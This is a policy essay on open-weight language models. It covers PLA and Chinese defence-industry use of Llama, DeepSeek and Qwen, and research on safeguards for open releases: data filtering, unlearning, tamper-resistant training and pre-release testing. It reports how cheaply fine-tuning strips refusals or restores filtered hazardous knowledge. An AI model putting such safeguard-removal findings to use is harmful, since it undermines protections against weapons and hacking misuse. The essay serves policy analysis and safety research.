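The best-known military case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for open-source intelligence, which is intelligence gathered from public information. Zhang, Li and colleagues built it from LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, and described it in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (2024). Some of the team worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The team thought ordinary language models invented too many facts for this work, so they fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online.

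ChatBIT's developers compared it with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other researchers had made from the same Llama model. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three similar measures. These gains are small, since such scores normally run from 0 to 100. They are also weak evidence of accuracy, because a false answer can share most of its words with a true one.

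Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that ChatBIT, which Chinese researchers built on Meta's Llama, outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as ChatGPT-4. But Cheung (2024) traced that figure in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* to a claim about Vicuna, so nobody had measured ChatBIT against GPT-4. The researchers hoped to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning and command decisions, but didn't say whether anyone had put it into service. Meta's licence forbade military use, and Meta called any use by the PLA unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce the ban.

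Llama's release saved the team very little money by a state's standards. If each record averaged 500 tokens, one pass over the data took about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than three hours on one H100. Training LLaMA-13B on its one trillion tokens took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost about $110,000 at $2 per GPU-hour and 40% of peak speed. Starting from Llama therefore avoided more than 99.9% of the computing cost, but an army could easily afford all of it. The team probably benefited more from not needing the skill and time to pretrain a good language model, which few groups knew how to do in early 2023.

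### From Llama to DeepSeek

Other Chinese researchers tried Llama in simulations. A team at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, had Llama 2 choose the overall settings for jamming enemy radar, while a reinforcement-learning program made the moment-to-moment adjustments. Cheung also describes work at Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, on using Llama 2 to control simulated forces. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) found several PLA patent applications that mention Llama.

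Military buyers turned to DeepSeek's R1 within weeks of its release in January 2025. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in military and defence-industry procurement documents, some of them repeats, and far fewer of Qwen or ChatGLM, a model family from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. Reuters' October 2025 investigation *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen.

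In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, described further requests they had found in their review of thousands of PLA documents. One unit wanted DeepSeek for translation and flight-path analysis, and others wanted it for propaganda or for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles.

| Base model | Who used or wanted it | Purpose | Reported result | Evidence |
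|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | Academy of Military Science and two universities | Answering questions about military intelligence | 2.4 BLEU points above Vicuna-13B | Research paper |
| Llama 2 | AVIC | Jamming radar | 25–31% higher reward in simulation | Research paper |
| Llama 2 7B | National University of Defense Technology | Processing satellite images | None | Patent application |
| ChatGLM | A Norinco research academy | Collecting and analysing intelligence | None | Patent |
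| DeepSeek | TRS, a contractor | Analysing public information | None measured | TRS says its customers include two PLA universities |
| DeepSeek | Norinco | Driving a combat-support vehicle | A speed of 50 km/h | Public unveiling |
| DeepSeek | Xi'an Technological University | Assessing battle plans | 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds | Research summary |
| DeepSeek | A military unit in Anhui | Automated attacks on a training network | None | Tender |
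| DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | A PLA laboratory | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | None | Tender |

Few of the reported results measure what would matter to a commander. AVIC's reward is a score its researchers defined for their own simulation. The vehicle's speed depends mostly on its engine. The university in Xi'an says its system does in 48 seconds what would take human planners 48 hours, but that comparison covers only speed, and Reuters could not verify it.

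A tender shows only that a unit wanted to buy something. The TRS entry is stronger evidence of use, but it is the seller's own claim. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, report that private companies have won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA. Some of these systems have therefore probably reached their buyers. A senior designer of Chinese fighter jets has said his team uses DeepSeek in its research. Still, Cheung and Lau call adoption "nascent". Over six months, they found dozens of documents naming DeepSeek on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is deploying such models, but concede that tenders can't support comprehensive claims about adoption.

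PLA researchers have doubts about using open models. Experts at an army academy consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous platforms, and report that a smaller DeepSeek model sometimes gives unstable or over-aggressive target assignments. Others worry that an enemy could study or manipulate a model whose weights are public.

American forces use open models as well. In November 2024 Meta began letting American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, and Scale AI adapted it into Defense Llama.

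### What Chinese developers learned from Llama

The second use, learning to train better models, leaves fewer records than a tender does, but developers' technical papers give some idea of it. *LLaMA* (2023) lists three main changes to the original transformer, all taken from earlier published work. Meta's researchers normalised the numbers going into each part of a layer instead of those coming out, which makes training more stable. They replaced a simple mathematical function inside each layer with one called SwiGLU. They also marked each token's position by rotating the numbers that represent the token, a method called "rotary embeddings" that came from researchers at a Chinese company.

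Chinese developers adopted the combination quickly. *MediaGPT* (2023) describes a model for Chinese news media that uses the Llama architecture. The Beijing company 01.AI also followed Llama's design for its first Yi models, but *Yi* (2024) describes the company's own data processing and pretraining, so it did not reuse Llama's weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba acknowledged following Llama in reports on their first language models. DeepSeek's R1 still uses SwiGLU and the same kind of normalisation, according to *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026).

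Llama probably helped these companies mainly by showing which published ideas worked well together in a large model. They could have learned that from Meta's paper even if Meta had withheld the weights, so a release rule that covered only weights would have prevented little of this benefit. The weights did give them a good model to practise fine-tuning on before they had their own.

Since then they have added a good deal themselves. *DeepSeek* (2025) credits the company with four main methods:

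- a form of attention that compresses the model's record of earlier tokens, so long inputs take less memory
- a design that splits each layer into many small "experts" and uses only a few for each token
- training the model to predict several tokens ahead
- GRPO, its reinforcement-learning algorithm

DeepSeek also did most of its heavy training calculations with 8-bit numbers, which saves time on scarce chips.

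Chinese open models have overtaken American ones of similar training compute. In Epoch AI's data to the end of 2025, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145 on the general capability index, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140. Each took just under 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Chinese developers may still depend on American work, since American agencies accuse several of them of large-scale distillation from closed models. If the agencies are right, these developers now learn more from closed American models than from open ones, and a limit on open releases would not affect this distillation.

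### The reversal and its consequences

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest family of derivatives on Hugging Face. In July, the top five models by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of models, were all Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. American companies have responded with their own open models, including a new one from the start-up Thinking Machines.

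American researchers now also use GRPO, a Chinese training method, and American companies build products on Chinese weights. A Chinese official could therefore object, as Americans did about Llama, that open releases give a rival free technology. But the American armed forces probably gain little from Chinese weights, because they can buy better closed models at home.

A state with no leading AI developer, by contrast, can download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 whether or not the United States restricts American companies. An American release rule would therefore deny it very little unless China adopted a similar one.

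*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that China's government has not decided how open its companies should be. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that "we must … encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as an endorsement of open weights. But the speech's second of four points was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and Xi closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness also dates back to a 2017 plan, written before modern language models existed. Luong, by contrast, says China has gone "all in" on open source.

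Webster's reading seems the safer one, because the Chinese government could stop these releases at any time and its reasons for allowing them are practical. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and perhaps cloud customers, and they put pressure on American rivals' prices. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve every user. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change officials' minds, since the state already monitors the internet closely and a leading model can need millions of dollars of hardware. A cyber threat to Chinese interests could change their minds. When Webster wrote in mid-August, officials had accepted the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so officials may judge its successors differently.

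### The model that a rival never releases

Amodei thinks the threat from a rival state depends on how capable its best model is, whether or not that model is open. Writing for Anthropic in July 2026, he argued that the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the PLA, for drones, and to the Ministry of State Security, for surveillance.

This argument is persuasive for Chinese models. If DeepSeek had never published weights, the Chinese government could still have asked the company for a copy. Publication mainly gives the PLA a wider choice of contractors who already know the model. McFaul and Bresnick focus on chips. As far as they know, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models, so slowing those laboratories would slow the PLA too.

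Amodei's argument works less well for American releases. If an American company published a model clearly better than anything in China, the PLA could use it immediately, and Chinese laboratories could study it and train on its outputs and reasoning. Openness would then improve the best model available to China. A small American model worse than Qwen or GLM would have no such effect.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic itself sells models to American defence customers, so Anthropic's argument is about capability "in the wrong state's hands" and not about safety. This description is fair. Someone who fears a loss of control over superintelligence has reason to worry about every state's programme and would not be reassured by an American lead.

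### What states would have built anyway

How much Llama helped the PLA depends on what its researchers would have used instead. By November 2023, seven months before the ChatBIT paper appeared, the Chinese defence contractor DataExa was showing an intelligence chatbot that ran on ChatGLM. A patent application that the Academy of Military Science filed in December 2024 mentions Llama alongside the Chinese models ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan, and BLOOM, an open model from an international project. By 2024, then, losing access to Llama would have meant switching to another base model, which would have taken perhaps a few weeks' work.

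Closed models were also an option for the PLA. Haver describes a PLA patent application that discusses fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's interface. OpenAI could cut off such a customer if it noticed one, but Meta could not cut off someone who had already downloaded its models' weights.

The comparison is harder to make for American openness as a whole. Without Llama, Qwen might have come later or been worse, so substituting Qwen for Llama hides part of Llama's effect. This doubt applies less to ChatGLM, because Tsinghua and Zhipu published an earlier large model in the series in 2022, before Llama. William Hannas, an analyst of Chinese technology at Georgetown University, told Pomfret and Pang that he saw no way to keep China out of the "cookie jar", given how closely its best scientists work with American ones. That seems right about published ideas, but it doesn't establish how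 many months the released weights saved.

Researchers could still test whether ChatBIT would have been worse without Llama, because LLaMA-13B and the Chinese models of 2023 remain available. They could fine-tune each model on the same military questions and have experts grade the answers. If the versions scored about the same, the answer would be no. If Llama's version was clearly better, they could look for the first Chinese model that matched it, and the time between LLaMA-13B's release and that model's would be a rough estimate of the head start.

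For a state with few AI researchers, the alternatives are much worse. A training run like R1's takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly $5.6 million of computing on the same assumptions as before. Many governments could pay that, but far fewer could obtain the chips and hire people who know how to train such a model. Large open models may therefore have saved such states several years.

### Small and narrow models in military use

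Most of the military cases since 2025 involve models too large for a strict open tier, such as one limited to 10^23 FLOP of training compute. R1 took 40 times that much, and Qwen-32B probably took about 35 times. DeepSeek-70B is probably the version of R1 that DeepSeek distilled into a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which would also be well over the limit.

ChatBIT's base model is one of the few that would have qualified, though narrowly. The team's own abstract names it as LLaMA-13B, and the training figures in Cheung's account fit that model, at about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Some accounts, including RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), instead name Llama 2 13B, which trained on about twice as much text. That would put it over the limit, at 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 2 7B, the base model in the satellite-image patent, also comes to about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Neither project has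 a known deployment, and PLA buyers moved to much larger models once they could get them.

Small models do have the military advantage of fitting on a drone or a vehicle. PLA experts want "lightweight" models for front-line equipment that has little computing power and may lose its connection. A very good small release could therefore be useful even to an army that already has GLM-5.3. But a state with a large model can cheaply distil it into small models that are already public, so a low open tier would save it little more than some engineering work.

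Narrow models raise a separate problem because they could have direct military uses. Two dozen of the tenders and patents that Reuters reviewed are for drones that recognise and track targets or fly in formation. Recognising a target requires a good image model but no language ability. Reuters doesn't trace these systems to open releases, but a published image recogniser could clearly help someone build one. A release threshold based on generality or compute would probably allow its release, while one based on hazard might not. Such a use wouldn't be a step towards a general agent, so it supports a different objection from the one that restriction advocates make.

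The military cases therefore give objectors little evidence against a tier limited to small or narrow models. Objectors have a better case against releasing an American model that is more capable than every Chinese one, and against large Chinese releases that reach states unable to build such models themselves.

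## Ways to reduce what an open tier gives away

Developers can keep knowledge of one dangerous subject out of an open model without making it noticeably worse at anything else. In the best-known study, 6.9-billion-parameter models that had learned very little hazardous biology still knew little after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about it. Attempts to restrict general abilities, such as reasoning and using tools, have worked only partly or been easy to undo. The available methods therefore do more to prevent particular kinds of misuse than to stop people from building a general agent. The main exception is a lower compute threshold, which limits every ability at once.

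### Leaving a subject out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, which takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP per model. For the most heavily filtered model, they removed the 8% to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list connected with dangerous biology. A more selective filter used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

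The test covers biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than guessing when they rated each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could compare all four options, perhaps by using clues in the wording. Filtering didn't measurably lower their scores for general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

The filter's effect also lasted more than ten times as long under hostile fine-tuning as the safeguards O'Brien and colleagues added to finished models for comparison. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but left the filter's effect intact, so a company that adapts a filtered model for an honest purpose is unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

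Yet O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount". Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter takes under $100 of computing for somebody who already has suitable text. Getting that text may be the main obstacle. The harmless dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to make, and a dangerous collection would probably need more expertise. The cost and expertise required would stop most amateurs but not a state.

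Filtering training data becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and phrases from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the compute. Neither method noticeably lowered scores on other subjects.

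Developers who want to reserve some knowledge for vetted users could build models with removable modules. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module left a model much like one that had never been trained on that subject. A developer could publish the model without its virology module and let approved laboratories use the full version. But Roland and colleagues tested the deletions against only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, and they expect that more fine-tuning would restore some of the deleted knowledge.

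Results from production models are less encouraging. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and suggest that success depends on details developers rarely publish. They also doubt that filtering can easily separate offensive hacking from defensive security, since both use much of the same knowledge.

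### Reasoning survives the filter

O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer to each question. An agent with a search tool could look for such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the agent's user could search too, so the extra danger may be small. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject searches as effectively as one that has it.

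The filter hardly hinders someone who wants to build a general agent, because the model can still read, reason and apply what it finds. O'Brien and colleagues rightly count the lack of side effects as a success, but it also means that the builder keeps almost all of the model's general capability.

A developer could try to filter out more general skills instead. Roland and colleagues' removal of Lisp suggests that a model can lose one programming language and keep others. Leaving out all code and all records of agents at work would presumably make a model a much worse agent. The main obstacle to reversing a biology filter is the shortage of good text, but builders who wanted to restore coding and agentic skills could download enormous public collections of code, along with training environments for agents. The filtered model would also be much less useful to honest users.

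Researchers could test how well such a filter withstands fine-tuning. They could train a small model on data without code or tool use, fine-tune it on public code, and record how much it costs to match an unfiltered model of the same size. If that cost came close to the cost of training a new model, filtering would become a serious answer to the objection about agents.

Public data causes a similar problem for narrow models. Protein language models predict missing pieces of protein sequences. As a precaution, developers of two well-known biological models have left many viruses out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues tested this kind of filtering on models with up to 3 billion parameters. It made the largest ones clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely changed their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most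 of which are public, restored the lost performance for less than $80. These tests measure skill with viral proteins in general, so they don't show how much danger the filter removed or the fine-tuning restored. They do suggest that even a strictly narrow model, the easiest kind to defend against the objection about agents, may need controls on sensitive biological data as well as a filter.

### Training a model to resist changes

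A developer can also train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or to forget a subject, and try to make the result survive later fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that people can undo current methods of this kind in minutes with dozens of training examples.

Developers of tamper-resistance methods often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers test them, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open models against nine kinds of attack, reports that results are hard to compare across studies because they use different attacks and measures. Removing safeguards is already common.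 In the late 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately altered to have none.

Starting earlier, during pretraining, seems to help. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and, at intervals during pretraining, trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. At 1 billion parameters, undoing this took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing a filter alone. At 113 million parameters it took only three times as much, so the method may work even better in larger models. However, undoing it in the 1-billion-parameter model still took only 2.09 million tokens, which one H100 at 40% of peak speed could process in about half a minute.

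Comparing the fine-tuning with the original training shows how far these defences are from making removal as expensive as building a new model.

| Safeguard | Model size | Fine-tuning in the test | Share of original training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out hazardous biology | 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens, with the effect still present | 0.06% |
| Filtering out viral proteins | 3 billion | Up to 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP to undo | 0.4% |
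| Filtering out medicine | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens to undo | 0.0005% |
| Filtering out medicine, with suppression during pretraining | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens to undo | 0.01% |

The rows use different measures of recovery. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, which probably happens before it can answer medical questions equally well. The shares also leave out the effort of finding the text. Even so, a group able to run 1% of the original training could run far more fine-tuning than any of these tests used.

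### Keeping a model inside its domain

The most useful answer to the objection would be a model that is good at one field, such as medicine, and that nobody could easily extend to anything else. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Exclusive Unlearning*. They had general models write varied text, then trained them to lose confidence in predicting it while also training them on the medical answers the researchers wanted to keep. The table gives their results for OLMo-2-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute.

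| Test (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, average of four sets | 50.6 | 47.5 |
| School mathematics | 71.3 | 0.4 |
| General knowledge, four options | 44.2 | 23.1 |
| Basic science, four options | 76.3 | 47.9 |

The model kept nearly all its medical ability but lost all its mathematical ability. It did no better than guessing on general knowledge. It kept some basic science, partly because questions about health and biology resemble the medical material.

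However, the forgetting was fragile. One of the treated models had resisted almost every attempt to get harmful answers. After fine-tuning on 400 examples of ordinary instructions, such attempts succeeded about 40% of the time. That test measured harmful answers, not mathematics, but Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the treatment had suppressed abilities without erasing them. They recommend the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards, which rules out open release.

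A model trained on the medical answers alone, starting from random weights, failed to learn basic language and scored nearly zero. A medical chatbot apparently needs broad language training first, and that training is what someone building agents wants.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, make a model hard to fine-tune for any task. They let pretraining change only a chosen 70% of the weights, then publish all the weights but keep secret which ones they trained. Fine-tuning without that information disturbs the untrained weights, and the model learns less. With a protected 1.1-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning raised accuracy at judging film reviews from 51% to 76%, compared with 83% for an ordinary model. On a test of whether a sentence answers a question, it raised accuracy from 51% to 64%, compared with 79%. The protection removed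 about a fifth of the improvement on the first task and over half on the second.

This is real progress, because the developer doesn't have to guess what people will use the model for. But these small classification tasks are far from training an agent, and a determined builder might make up the difference with more data. *Patronus* (2025), a paper on image generators, likewise notes that earlier research on preventing fine-tuning focused on simple classification.

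Other researchers have tried to remove single skills. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) cut a model's performance at skills such as mathematics or Python programming by over 80% in most cases, while other skills fell by less than 10%. Their more effective method needs no further training and makes the model abstain when it detects the unwanted skill, so anyone with the weights could presumably switch off the check. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) suggests that removing skills more precisely is hard because they are spread across a network's parts, so deleting parts can't fully separate the wanted skills from the rest.

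### Testing what others could make of a model

Testing before release can cover general ability if the testers fine-tune the model themselves and measure what it can then do. The UK AI Security Institute calls this a crucial step for open releases and ranks full-access audits and data filtering as the two most important measures. Few developers run such tests. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported them before release.

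A test of this kind protects people only if it measures the right thing and a bad result stops the release. Most tests measure whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, whereas restriction advocates would want to know how good an AI engineer it could become. There is no technical reason not to test for both. Testing a base model thoroughly would also save a regulator from testing thousands of derivatives, because the result estimates what any of them could become.

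Testers are still limited to the methods of their day, so attacks like those of O'Brien and colleagues give only a lower bound on what a model could do in the worst case. A crude allowance for later progress is to give testers more money than the people they are guarding against. If those people have a budget B, methods get cheaper by a factor of g each year, and the result has to hold for H years, then

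testing budget = B × g^H

To match what a group with $100,000 could do three years from now, testers would need $2.7 million today if costs fall threefold a year and $100 million if they fall tenfold. A large company could afford $2.7 million but a university could not, so governments would probably have to pay to test small models. Testers also can't learn what an entirely new method will do by spending more on today's methods.

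### Delaying a release

Delaying the release of a model's weights holds back all of its abilities, including general agentic skills as well as specific hazardous ones. Developers can first offer access through their own servers, watch how people use the model, and publish the weights later if nothing alarming happens. Z.ai did a short version of this when it spent two extra weeks testing GLM-5.3 before publishing it.

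A short delay may make no difference to the groups that matter. In the earlier example, a group with $5 million could afford to build an agent after about 1.3 years with an open model, or 2.7 years without one. Delaying the model's release by one year wouldn't hold up this group, because it couldn't yet afford to use the model. A two-year delay would hold it up by about nine months, and a delay of 2.7 years would remove the open model's whole benefit to it. Delays are more effective against people who can use a model on the day it comes out, such as criminals looking for a hacking tool, and they give defenders time to repair software.

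Casper and colleagues also examine two kinds of release that stop short of publishing all the weights, though neither is ready to replace simply delaying a release. In a split deployment, users run most of the model themselves and the developer keeps some layers on its own server. This would let the developer monitor use and cut off access, but attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts, and nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to hide. The other method, encryption that lets people run a model without reading its weights, currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters.

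### Limiting what closed models teach

Limits on closed models' outputs also help keep general capability from spreading, because developers use those outputs to teach small models reasoning and agentic skills. So far, these limits have greatly reduced such copying but have not ended it.

The developer of the open model can apply the other repairs but not these limits. A tiered rule that relied on these limits would have to place duties on developers in the closed tier, such as hiding detailed reasoning and checking the identity of heavy users.

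A regulator cannot assume that a safeguard that resists ordinary fine-tuning will also resist distillation. Casper and colleagues list distillation among the forms of tampering that researchers have not yet tried against tamper-resistant training. A good test would be to train a filtered model on a strong teacher model's answers about permitted subjects, then check whether it also gets better at using hazardous material that someone gives it.

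### Whether partial repairs are enough

Researchers who work on these methods generally think they are worthwhile, though none claims that they make open release safe. The UK AI Security Institute says that no current method offers hard guarantees, but that several together can meaningfully reduce risk. It also lists keeping high-risk models closed as a strong defence. Casper, who considers open models highly beneficial for research, said that progress on tamper resistance after pretraining had been very limited, but he expected it to improve.

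In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes banning open models as a class but wants the government to review them and ban those that fail. Critics call such a review pointless because bad actors will use a version with the safeguards removed. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to exempt them from review. A better reply is that reviewers can test the model with its safeguards removed.

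For enforcement, he would rely on hosting sites such as Hugging Face, cloud companies and cooperation with China. Those measures would keep a banned model away from most ordinary users but would do little about a group that already has a copy and its own chips.

Restriction advocates have a much stricter standard. Under Barnett's definition, a filter that somebody can reverse for $100 would hardly change a model's classification. A test that gives only a lower bound also cannot provide the confidence that MIRI asked for in 2024. Advocates could accept every result in *Deep Ignorance* and still want the model closed, because they mainly fear an AI system that can improve other AI systems, which it can do without knowing about viruses.

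The advocates' standard seems too strict for misuse. A safeguard that can be removed only with scarce text and some skill will stop some people who would otherwise have caused harm, and it barely affects honest users. But its value also depends on what is already public, so filters help most in models that would otherwise be the first open ones to offer a dangerous kind of help. Those models are usually large.

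The advocates have the stronger argument about general agents so far. A defender of the open tier has to show that its models are too weak to become dangerous agents even after the best available training, and the filters and tamper-resistant methods do little to show that.
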